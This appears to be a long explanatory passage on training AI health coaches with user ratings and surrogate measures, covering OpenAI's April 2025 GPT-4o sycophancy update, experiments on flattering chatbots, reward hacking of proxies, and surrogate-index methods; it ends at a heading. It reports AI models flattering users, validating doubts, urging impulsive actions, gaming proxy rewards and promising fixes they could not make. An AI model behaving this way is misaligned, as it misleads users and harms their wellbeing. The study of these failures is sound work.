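With thumbs data, it instead predicts whether a single reply would get a thumbs-up.

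Suppose someone tells a walking coach that they are too tired for today's walk. Reply A says that rest is fine, and reply B suggests ten minutes round the block. If 70% of people prefer A, the formula puts its score 0.85 above B's. Training then typically maximises the score minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, the optimal odds of A over B are $e^{0.85/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ the coach writes A 70% of the time, but with $\beta = 0.2$ it writes A about 99% of the time, so the 30% of people who preferred B hardly ever get it. Training would favour A even if B got more people walking, because the ratings don't measure walking.

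### What one rating can contain

A user rating a coach's reply knows what it says, how it made them feel and roughly what their week looks like. They can judge whether the coach understood the question and remembered their bad knee. They may also know things that no sensor records. For example, someone who has already given up on 6 am runs four times can predict that they will give up again, so they have a good reason to give a low rating to a plan that includes them.

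Users rate a reply before they have acted on it. The rating can predict whether they will be walking in month six only if it reflects what they already know or feel, or some quality of the reply that also affects later behaviour. This puts useful challenges at a disadvantage, because they are unpleasant at once and help later. A single low rating also doesn't show whether the plan is unsafe, clashes with the person's work shifts or simply takes effort.

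Users differ in how much they want a coach to push them. In the exercise app that Jörke and colleagues tested, one participant complained that the coach accepted whatever they proposed, which a good trainer would not do. Another said it was talking them out of exercising. A third liked the coach's approach because trainers at the gym had always pushed them. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings, with no information about who is asking, would give the same reply the highest score for all three.

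Designers can drift towards pleasing replies even when no algorithm is optimising for them. When Jörke and colleagues tried shortening their coach's replies before the study, the coach came across as less empathetic and supportive. They therefore allowed longer replies, though they knew that verbosity is associated with poorer counselling. Participants then often complained that the coach was verbose.

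### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete.

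The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

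For example, suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 points below an honest one on the primary signal and 0.5 points above it on the predicted thumbs score. If the total reward is the primary score plus $w$ times the thumbs score, the honest reply wins when $w$ is below 0.6. Above that, the flattering reply wins, even though the primary signal is as good as before.

OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model because the user data was positive. That data came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test missed sycophancy for the same reason the training did.

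This is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own mistake. The company calls it an early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. For a health coach, that would be at best a partial fix, because someone can be satisfied for a year with a coach that never gets them walking.

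### How people rate agreement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on how flattering replies affect people. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third. In two of the three, people imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, conducted live, people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified.

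The table gives the difference between the flattering and the critical version, in points on seven-point scales.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, second version (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
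| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

So people preferred the version that left them less willing to apologise or change. They also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, which is a little closer to behaviour than a stated intention. In those messages, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

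The experiments compare two extremes, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. The difference in quality ratings was also strikingly small, at about 9% in the live chat, which implies that the model instructed to find people's conduct unjustified still scored around 5 out of 7. People evidently don't mark a model down much for disagreeing with them. But an algorithm that maximises ratings can turn a modest preference for agreement into a model that agrees almost every time, as with the tired walker.

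Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, but this did not significantly change how people judged the dispute. The damage came from endorsing what the person had done, so a coach can probably be warm while pointing out that someone has missed three sessions.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) filled two of the gaps with a neutral comparison and a longer trial. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. Many of these involved a doubtful decision, such as neglecting sleep, similar to what a health coach hears.

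After each conversation, people using the sycophantic version found it more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to act on its advice. At the end of the study, they did no better than the neutral group on intellectual humility or on how well other people understood them. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations), though this was an exploratory measure. Their preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than the AI was also 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group.

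In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions and choose one to continue with. Of the participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

These experiments are good evidence that users give higher ratings to responses that agree with them. They are weaker evidence about health behaviour, which none of them tracked. A stronger intention to act on advice could help if the advice is good, but it does harm when the coach has just agreed that the person should skip another week.

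### Trials that measured both ratings and activity

Jörke and colleagues compared their language-model coach with a similar app that had no coach. People with the coach rated their experience and the advice more highly at both the beginning and the end of the trial. Their belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, against 0.8 in the other group, and their enjoyment of exercise rose by 0.3, against 0.2. Confidence in their ability to exercise regularly did not change in either group. The researchers ran no significance tests on these answers, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

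Participants walked on average 1,680 more steps a day than before the study, but the increase was 692 steps smaller with the coach than without it (standard error 432). Over the four weeks, however, the coached group's trend was better by 229 daily steps per week (standard error 137). Neither difference is statistically significant. If both were real, the ratings and beliefs would have been a better guide to the later weeks than the early step counts. Jörke and colleagues favour something like this reading, because theories of behaviour change hold that beliefs shift before behaviour does. The results fit equally well with a coach that people enjoy but that does not increase their activity further.

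Silacci, Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, reviewed 13 studies of such systems and found that only three, including Jörke and colleagues' trial, had measured activity objectively. In one of the others, also led by Silacci, 280 young adults had a human exercise partner, an AI partner or none. People formed a stronger working alliance, a sense of cooperating towards a shared goal, with AI partners. Yet those with a human partner took more steps than those whose AI partner appeared as a cyborg. Overall activity was no higher than in the control group, and 54% of participants dropped out.

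In the remaining study, of 66 adults, ratings were consistent with step counts. A humorous chatbot increased step counts more than a humourless one did, and participants' self-reported engagement statistically accounted for the difference.

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch between ratings and behaviour in the opposite direction from sycophancy. Over six weeks, 13 people used three versions of a WhatsApp exercise coach that differed only in how much empathy they expressed. Participants struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful, but average step counts rose more with the more empathetic versions. With 13 people this is only a hint, but it suggests that ratings don't always favour the warmer coach, and that a warmer coach may sometimes work better.

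The PEARL walking trial used ratings more cautiously. People could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Lee and colleagues gave the algorithm the past week's feedback as information about the person, but kept steps as the reward. The algorithm could thus learn that people who dislike their messages respond to different ones, without being rewarded for good ratings. In the exit survey, favourable answers about customisation were most common in the group whose messages the algorithm chose, though only 37% of that group's 605 respondents gave them.

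The group that gave higher ratings was the more active one in PEARL and the humour study, but the less active one in Silacci's and Li's studies. These four comparisons differ too much to calculate how often ratings identify the more effective coach, but they give no reason to assume that the better-liked coach is more effective.

### A policy that was best on average

An average rating can also hide the people a coach serves badly. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, had seven students discuss their own health data with a language-model coach. The coach could search the web, run code to draw charts, or send emails. The students rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars. The researchers' reward for each reply was

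$$R = \alpha R_{\text{user}} + \beta R_{\text{tool}} + \gamma R_{\text{eng}}.$$

$R_{\text{user}}$ is the student's rating. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the coach used a tool successfully, −1 if the tool failed, and 0 if it used none. $R_{\text{eng}}$ is a small score for things like speed and clear structure. For students with low health literacy (less skill in finding and using health information), the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. For other students they were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so successful tool use counted more than satisfaction.

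Ozolcer and Bae then used offline policy evaluation to estimate from the logs how other policies would have scored. If the real coach used a tool in 40% of similar situations and the policy being tested would always use one, each logged reply with a tool counts 2.5 times and each reply without one counts zero times. They also corrected for the replies that students didn't rate.

Always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, at 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one (−0.045 to 0.198). The next table breaks down the results by students' health literacy and by their self-efficacy (confidence in their own ability to cope). A positive number means that always using a tool did better than never using one.

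| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Difference in tool and engagement score | Difference in satisfaction (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

The policy with the best average served confident students with low health literacy worst, on both measures. Estimated satisfaction fell in three of the four groups. Across all students, the always-tool policy also scored slightly lower than the no-tool policy on satisfaction and lower on the unweighted tool and engagement score, leading only on the weighted total. Ozolcer and Bae caution that the columns use different estimation methods and aren't additive, but designers should be uneasy about a policy whose lead depends so heavily on how the total is calculated.

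With only seven students in four groups, the differences may be between individuals rather than types of people. "Harm" here means a lower estimated reward for the conversation, and nobody measured whether the students slept better or exercised more. Reporting results for each group is still worth copying because it takes almost no extra work.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings catch faults that behavioural data would take months to reveal, if it revealed them at all. In explaining its own failure, OpenAI still says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ozolcer and Bae's students gave replies an average of 4.08 stars when a tool worked and 3.58 when it failed. In Jörke and colleagues' trial, the usability score fell by 11.6 points out of 100 in the group with the coach and by 4.7 in the group without it. The coach sometimes made errors when editing plans and then promised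 to fix them later, which it couldn't do, and a step counter would not have identified that fault.

A coach also can't help people who have stopped using it. Suppose one coach adds 300 steps a day for those who stay but keeps half its users, while a more likeable one adds 200 and keeps 80%. If those who leave gain nothing, the first adds an average of 150 steps a day per person who started, and the second adds 160.

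It is less certain how quickly people abandon a coach that challenges them. In Li and colleagues' study, the fewest people dropped out when they started with the most empathetic version, but again there were only 13 participants. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, dropout did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. Those participants were paid, including a $10 bonus for finishing every session, so ordinary users might be less patient. Still, designers shouldn't assume that a coach has to agree with people to keep them.

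### Using ratings without training a flatterer

One option is to treat ratings as a minimum standard. The designer sets a floor, perhaps a predicted rating of three stars, and chooses among the replies above it by their expected effect on behaviour. These are invented figures for the tired walker:

| Reply | Predicted rating | Chance of a walk today |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees that rest is fine | 4.5 | 10% |
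| Suggests ten minutes round the block | 3.8 | 30% |
| Scolds the person for making excuses | 1.9 | 35% |

A coach trained only on satisfaction ratings learns to agree with users, while one trained only on whether they walk today learns to scold them. Adding a minimum satisfaction rating to the walking goal leads the coach to suggest a ten-minute walk instead. Ratings above the minimum add nothing to the reward, so training does not favour flattery. The minimum should apply to each group of users as well as to the average, because an acceptable average can hide very low ratings in one group, such as the confident students with low health literacy in Ozolcer and Bae's estimates.

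Developers can also ask for the rating later. After a week, a person knows whether they kept to the plan when a meeting ran late or it rained, so their answer to "Did last week's plan work for you?" can draw on experience that an immediate rating can't include. But delay may not remove the appeal of flattery. Over the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic version and kept rating its conversations as more helpful. They gave those ratings straight after each conversation, so the trial doesn't test ratings given a week later, but it does show that the appeal can last for weeks. Late ratings also come disproportionately from people who are still using the coach.

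Asking about specific qualities looks more promising. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), for recognising their strengths (0.73) and for giving them certainty (0.39). For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07 and not significant. A designer could therefore reward the answer to "Did this give you something practical to try?" and leave out "Did you feel understood?" However, the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation, and heavy training on the practical question might inflate that answer too. Asking whether the coach was objective seems less useful, because Cheng and colleagues found that people described the flattering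 and the critical versions as objective about equally often.

Whichever ratings the designer uses, it makes sense to measure separately how often the coach agrees with users. Cheng and colleagues calculate an action endorsement rate, the share of approvals among replies that explicitly approve or disapprove of what the user did. For a walking coach, the designer could write 200 messages in which someone proposes to skip or shrink a plan, half with a good reason such as a fever and half without. After each round of training, the coach should still approve nearly all the proposals that have a good reason. If it approves more of the others as its ratings rise, it is probably learning to flatter.

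## Checking whether an early measure can stand in for a late one

Completed sessions, next-day steps, self-reports and ratings can all predict later activity, but a coach that raises one of them doesn't necessarily make people more active later. Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a cancer drug by tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients live. They call such an early measure a surrogate, and their conditions for trusting one apply to coaches almost unchanged.

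### Prentice's condition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed the condition that most later work starts from. Let $W$ be the treatment a person receives, $S$ the early measure, $X$ the person's starting characteristics and $Y$ the late outcome. In the version used by Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, the surrogacy condition amounts to

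$$P(Y \mid S, X, W) = P(Y \mid S, X).$$

In words, once we know $S$ and $X$, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict $Y$. For example, if two people of the same age and fitness each completed three walks in week 4, one with a coach and one without, they must have the same chance of being active at six months. If the coached person's chance is lower, the count of walks doesn't capture some difference between them that affects later activity.

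Prentice also required the surrogate to predict the outcome. Otherwise, a treatment could change the surrogate a great deal without affecting the outcome.

A measure can meet the condition for one comparison and fail it for another. Prentice points out that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood pressure drugs, but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. A count of walks may be fine for comparing reminders at 7 am and 8 am, which probably work in much the same way, but poor for comparing reminders with lessons in planning. Sigerson and colleagues consulted platform experts, most of whom thought that a forecast learned from notification experiments could be very misleading about changes to content ranking.

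The early measure also has to be detailed enough. Prentice considers using the complete disappearance of a tumour as a surrogate for survival. This fails if one drug is more toxic. It also fails if one drug more often shrinks tumours without removing them, because a yes-or-no measure ignores partial shrinkage. Recording only whether someone exercised in week 4 has the same weakness, since it ignores how often they exercised. A more detailed measure would capture partial shrinkage or extra exercise, but it wouldn't account for toxicity.

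### The causal paths

Suppose the walking coach runs for three months, and its designers want people to be active at six months, when they no longer have it. The early measure is the number of planned walks a person completes in week 4. Three causal paths matter:

- The coach gets people to complete more walks in week 4, and those walks make them more active at six months, perhaps by starting a habit.
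- The coach changes later activity in ways that the week 4 count misses. Reminders may leave people dependent on being reminded, while practice in planning may teach a skill they keep.
- Motivation that people had before they met the coach leads both to more walks in week 4 and to more activity at six months.

The surrogate is meant to capture the path through the walks. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) therefore splits Prentice's condition into two requirements. The whole effect of the treatment must pass through the early measure, and the early measure and the outcome must have no hidden common cause.

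Motivation still matters when a coin toss decides who gets reminders, even though the two groups are then equally motivated on average. An invented example shows why. Less motivated people do two walks a week and motivated people do three. Each weekly walk adds 4 active minutes a week at six months, and being motivated adds another 4 by itself. Reminders add one walk for everybody and, for now, have no other effect.

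| Person | Reminders | Walks in week 4 | Active minutes at six months | Forecast from past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less motivated | No | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Motivated | No | 3 | 68 | 68 |
| Less motivated | Yes | 3 | 64 | 68 |
| Motivated | Yes | 4 | 72 | 76 |

The past data come from people without reminders. Among them, each extra walk is associated with 8 more minutes of later activity, but only half of that is due to the walk. When reminders add a walk, the forecast therefore rises by 8 minutes while actual activity rises by 4. Prentice's condition also fails, because among people who did three walks, those with reminders are 4 minutes less active later than those who reached three through their own motivation.

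If the designers had measured motivation perfectly at the start, they could include it in $X$ and remove the problem. But *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) gives motivation and ability as examples of common causes that researchers don't observe, so adjusting for the recorded variables may not be enough. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, in which researchers compared estimates from non-experimental data with the true experimental effects. Even methods with extensive controls were often biased and sometimes gave the wrong sign. However, two organisations told the workshop that their forecasts from such data correlated highly with long-term effects in experiments. A biased slope can still lead to good decisions if the changes being compared work in similar ways.

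Using past data in a new trial also requires the relation between the early measure and the outcome to be the same in both. Athey and colleagues call this comparability:

$$P(Y \mid S, X, \text{past data}) = P(Y \mid S, X, \text{new trial}).$$

It could fail if the past data came from people who had bought their own wristbands and the new trial enrols patients referred by their doctors. Three walks in week 4 might reflect enthusiasm in the buyers and obedience in the patients. The season could matter too, because someone four weeks into a programme in June will reach six months in winter. Sigerson and colleagues add that short experiments over-represent very active users and can miss people who don't open the app during the test. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Hands Make Light Work* that average outcomes generally fluctuated more over time than treatment effects did in 196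 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. This is a reason to be wary of forecasts built on outcomes from another period.

### When more walks mean less activity later

Suppose the designers have to choose between frequent reminders and planning practice. Reminders add 1 walk a week, and planning practice adds 0.4. Reminders also reduce activity at six months by 6 minutes a week, because people who came to depend on them do less once the reminders stop. Planning practice adds 3 minutes through a skill people keep using. The slopes are the same as before.

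| Effect on the average person | Frequent reminders | Planning practice |
|---|---|---|
| Walks in week 4 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Naive forecast, at 8 minutes per walk | +8 | +3.2 |
| True effect through walks, at 4 minutes per walk | +4 | +1.6 |
| True effect by other paths | −6 | +3 |
| Total true effect at six months | −2 | +4.6 |

The forecast has the wrong sign for reminders and ranks the two options in the wrong order. *Criteria for surrogate end points* named this the surrogate paradox, in which the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

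Correcting for motivation would not have prevented the designers' mistake. It halves both forecasts, to +4 and +1.6, but the forecast for reminders is still higher. Because reminders produce more walks, they rank first whenever every walk is given the same positive value. The effect that doesn't come through the walks reverses the order.

The order of the programmes is also easier to reverse than the sign of a programme's effect. Reminders lead planning practice by only 2.4 minutes on the path through walks, so planning practice is the better choice if it leads by more than that on the other paths. Reminders would be worse than nothing only if their other effects subtracted more than 4 minutes. This fits the Singapore trial, where the order of the three programmes changed but all three stayed ahead of the control group.

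*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts a well-known case from medicine. Regulators approved a drug because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that a harmful side effect is worst when it grows with the benefit. With a cancer drug, a bigger improvement in the surrogate is still a good sign if the risk of lethal toxicity is unrelated to it, but patients may gain nothing if the risk rises with the improvement. Reminders could easily have the same problem, because sending more of them would produce both more walks and more dependence.

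The paradox can also occur without any side effect, if the coach changes the early measure in the wrong people. Suppose half the users are regular walkers, whose activity at six months doesn't depend on an extra walk now. The other half are beginners, for whom each extra weekly walk now adds 8 minutes of activity at six months. The average is still 4 minutes per extra walk. Reminders lead regulars to take 2 more walks a week but annoy beginners, who take half a walk less. The average count rises by 0.75, so even a forecast that uses the correct average predicts a gain of 3 minutes. In fact, activity at six months doesn't change for regulars and falls by 4 minutes for beginners, an average loss of 2 minutes.

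*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar possibility for streaming services. A change might greatly increase viewing among subscribers who would have stayed anyway and slightly reduce it among those close to cancelling. Forecasting each group separately solves the problem, provided the designers know which groups to separate.

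### Coaching that continues after week 4

The surrogacy condition is most plausible when the treatment ends before the early measurement, as with a short training course, but a coach usually continues after it. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2023) shows that when treatment continues, a surrogate forecast covers only the treatment people received up to the measurement. Designers who used walks in week 4 as the surrogate would in effect be forecasting what happens if the coach stops in week 4.

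The missing weeks of coaching can affect the late outcome in two ways. First, they give dependence or skill more time to develop. For example, if each month of reminders reduces later activity by 2 minutes, the loss is about 2 minutes after four weeks and 6 minutes after three months. Second, a coach that is still running when researchers measure the late outcome can affect it directly.

If the coaching ends, designers could take the early measure just afterwards, perhaps by counting walks in the two weeks after the last message. This might reveal a drop caused by dependence on the coach. Designers would have to wait three months instead of one, but that is still less than six. If people use the coach indefinitely, there is no end point to measure from, so designers need either a longer trial or one of the estimators that relax the surrogacy condition.

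### How optimisation breaks the relation

Even a relation that held in every past experiment can fail once a team or an algorithm starts optimising the early measure. In an example Sigerson and colleagues report from one of the platform experts, past experiments show a correlation between engagement at 7 days and at 60 days, so a team might try to raise the 7-day figure by sending notifications every seven days.

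An early measure can stop predicting a late one when a team tries to raise it. Suppose a walking app has 100 new users. On day 7, 40 of them open the app unprompted, and 50% of those are still walking regularly on day 60. Of the 60 who don't open it, 10% are, which makes 26 regular walkers in total. The team then starts sending everyone a notification on day 7, which brings back 30 of the 60. At the old rates, 70 returning users and 30 others should produce 38 regular walkers. But tapping a notification doesn't make those 30 people any more likely to keep walking, so the total is still 26. The share of day 7 users who are walking regularly on day 60 has fallen from 50% (20 of 40) to about 33% (23 of 70).

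The old correlation was real, because opening the app unprompted was a sign that someone had become interested in walking. A learning algorithm would probably still choose the notification, since getting someone to open the app is much easier than getting them interested in walking. In the traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, average speed correlated with shorter commutes under ordinary driving but then stopped being a reliable measure.

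Adding a second early measure can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of adverts, where clicks predict purchases if the adverts are informative, as past ones were, but not if a new advert is clickbait. Measuring time spent on the seller's website as well helps to distinguish the two cases. Similarly, a walking coach could count walks on days without a reminder as well as total walks. This reduces the risk of being misled but doesn't remove it, because the algorithm might still raise both measures without producing lasting behaviour.

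Another option is to train for the worst case. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward with a given correlation to the true one, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable of them. In their experiments, this gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that optimises one fixed proxy. To use it for a coach, the designers would need a rough estimate of how strongly their early measure correlates with lasting behaviour, which again takes long-term data.

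### Questions to ask, and the data that would answer them

*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) analyses how the surrogate paradox arises. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from that work for judging the risk of the paradox. The first three rows below adapt those questions to coaching, and the other rows cover the further problems described above.

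| Question | Data that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Could the coach harm later behaviour in a way the early measure misses? | A randomised trial that records treatment, early measure and late outcome for the same people |
| Could motivation, free time or health explain why the early measure predicts the outcome? | Measurements of these before coaching starts or, better, past randomised trials with long follow-up |
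| Does the coach raise the early measure in the people for whom it matters? | Early and late effects for separate groups, such as beginners and regulars |
| Does coaching continue after the early measure? | The date each function stopped, and a further measurement soon after the last message |
| Does the past relation hold for the new users? | Late outcomes for a random sample of new users, including those who rarely open the app |
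| Has training changed what the early measure means? | The same follow-up, repeated with people coached by the newly trained policy |

Designers can't answer most of these questions with the data they normally use for a forecast. The new trial records the treatment and the early measure but not yet the outcome, while the past data often record the early measure and the outcome but not the treatment. Athey and colleagues prove that no pattern in two such datasets can rule out the surrogacy and comparability conditions, and a forecast may fit the past data extremely well even when neither condition holds.

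If all the variables are recorded for the same people, the designers can test surrogacy by comparing late outcomes between treatment groups among people with the same early measure and starting characteristics. This test needs a large sample. If weekly active minutes have a standard deviation of 80 among otherwise similar people, the designers need about 2,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-minute gap. A small trial that finds no gap is therefore only weak evidence that the early measure is safe to use.

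A trial that large would also measure the long-term effect directly, so the designers wouldn't need a surrogate for that version of the coach. The surrogate would be useful only if they could reuse it for later versions that work in similar ways. Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results across several studies. Nobody could build a full library for coaching quickly, but a company that tests reminder schedules every few months might gradually build a small one.

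Until then, the designers can at least calculate how large a violation would have to be to change their decision. Let $c$ be the largest plausible gap in the late outcome between coached and uncoached people with the same $S$ and $X$. If a coin toss assigns the coach and the comparability condition holds, Athey and colleagues' bound puts the true effect within

$$\text{forecast} \pm c \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\rho(S,X)\,(1-\rho(S,X))\right]}{1/4},$$

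where $\rho(S,X)$ is the probability that someone with those values had the coach. The fraction is between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the early measure barely distinguishes coached people from uncoached ones, as is likely for a coach with a small effect. A forecast of +8 minutes then guarantees a benefit only if the designers can rule out a gap of 8 minutes or more.

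## Building a surrogate index and turning it into a reward

A count of walks in week 4 misses any effect a coach has on later activity through other means, such as teaching someone to plan. Designers can capture more of these effects by recording several early measures and combining them into a surrogate index, a forecast of the late outcome. Athey and colleagues, who circulated the method in 2019 and published it in a journal in 2026, estimate each measure's weight from past data, so designers don't have to guess how much enjoyment matters compared with attendance.

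### The procedure, with a small example

The method combines past data on starting characteristics $X$, early measures $S$ and the late outcome $Y$ with a new experiment in which $Y$ has not yet been measured.

1. In the past data, fit a model that predicts $Y$ from $S$ and $X$.
2. Use the model to forecast $Y$ for everyone in the new experiment.
3. Compare the average forecast in the two arms.

In symbols, the index is

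$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\ X=x,\ \text{past data}],$$

and if a coin toss assigned the treatment, the estimated long-term effect is

$$\hat\tau = \text{average of } \hat\mu(S,X) \text{ with treatment} - \text{average of } \hat\mu(S,X) \text{ without it}.$$

This estimates the true effect if the surrogacy and comparability conditions both hold.

As an invented example, take an exercise coach whose designers care about active minutes a week at six months. In week 4 they record how many sessions a person started without a prompt ($S_1$), in how many different contexts the person exercised, such as "park after work" ($S_2$), and how much they enjoyed it on a scale from 1 to 7 ($S_3$). $X$ is active minutes a week before coaching. A regression on past users gives

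$$\hat Y = 10 + 0.4X + 12S_1 + 6S_2 + 5S_3.$$

The forecast is 10 + 24 + 24 + 18 + 25 = 101 minutes for someone who started at 60 minutes and, in week 4, did two unprompted sessions in three contexts and rated enjoyment at 5.

The designers now randomly assign new users to frequent reminders or to planning practice. Starting activity is the same in both groups, so only the early measures affect the comparison.

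| Week 4 average | Reminders | Planning practice | Difference | Weight | Effect on forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted sessions | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 12 | +6 |
| Contexts | 1.8 | 2.3 | +0.5 | 6 | +3 |
| Enjoyment | 4.6 | 4.4 | −0.2 | 5 | −1 |
| Total | | | | | +8 |

The forecast is 8 minutes a week higher for planning practice. If the reminder group completed 3.5 sessions in all and the planning group 3.0, designers who only counted sessions would have chosen reminders.

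The shortcut of multiplying each difference by its weight works only for a linear model like this one. If enjoyment matters more for beginners than for regulars, the designers have to forecast each person's outcome separately and then take averages.

### A test with nine years of data

Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s with randomised trials at several sites. They treated Riverside, with 5,445 people, as the new experiment and hid its long-term results. The past data came from 13,725 people at three other sites, with no record of who had received the training. The outcome was the average employment rate over 36 quarters, which the programme had raised by 6.4 percentage points.

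| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Forecast from the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then shrank, so anyone who assumed that the effect in the first six quarters would continue would have overestimated it by almost a factor of two. The index's estimate was very close to the actual effect, even though Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find while the other sites put more emphasis on training.

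With one quarter of data, however, the index was much too low. The surrogacy condition also failed direct tests when the index used three quarters or fewer. A team without the long-term results could not have known that six quarters were enough and three were not. Predicting the 36-quarter average from the first six quarters was also a little easier than it looks, because those quarters make up a sixth of the average.

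### Using the forecast as a reward

To train a coach on the index, the designers give the algorithm each person's forecast $\hat Y$ as the reward once the week 4 measures arrive. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this for a policy that chooses one action per person.

Choosing actions takes less accuracy than estimating their effects. With two actions, the index only has to identify the better one for each kind of person. If planning practice helps beginners by 2 minutes and the index estimates 8, the policy still chooses correctly. If reminders are better by 1 minute but the index ranks planning practice higher, the policy chooses wrongly but loses only that minute. The loss is serious only when the index ranks the actions wrongly and their true effects differ greatly, as when reminders create dependence that no early measure reflects.

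Each person in the experiment received only one action, so the algorithm also needs an estimate of what would have happened under the other. Yang and colleagues fit a second model $m(x,a)$, which predicts the index from starting characteristics and the action, and then correct it with the person's actual result:

$$\text{score}(a) = m(x,a) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}}{p(a \mid x)}\left(\hat Y - m(x,a)\right).$$

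Here $A$ is the action the person received, $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the experiment assigned action $a$, and $\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}$ is 1 if the person received action $a$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a coin toss assigned someone to planning practice, the second model predicted 90 minutes, and their index was 101. Their score for planning is 90 + 11/0.5 = 112, and their score for reminders is the model's prediction. Individual scores are noisy, but because the designers know the assignment probabilities, the averages for groups of similar people are right even if the second model is poor. The algorithm then looks for the rule that gives people the actions with the highest scores.

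The new policy should keep some randomness. Yang and colleagues resample the data many times, recalculate the best policy each time, and choose each action with a probability equal to the share of resamples in which it was best. If planning practice is best for beginners in 80 resamples out of 100, the coach gives it to 80% of beginners. The designers can later compare them with the other 20% to check whether the policy is still right.

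A coach that makes two decisions a day has made about 56 by the end of week 4, and they all share a single forecast. The index shortens the wait for a reward, but the algorithm still has to determine which decisions contributed to it.

### Why the index needs refitting

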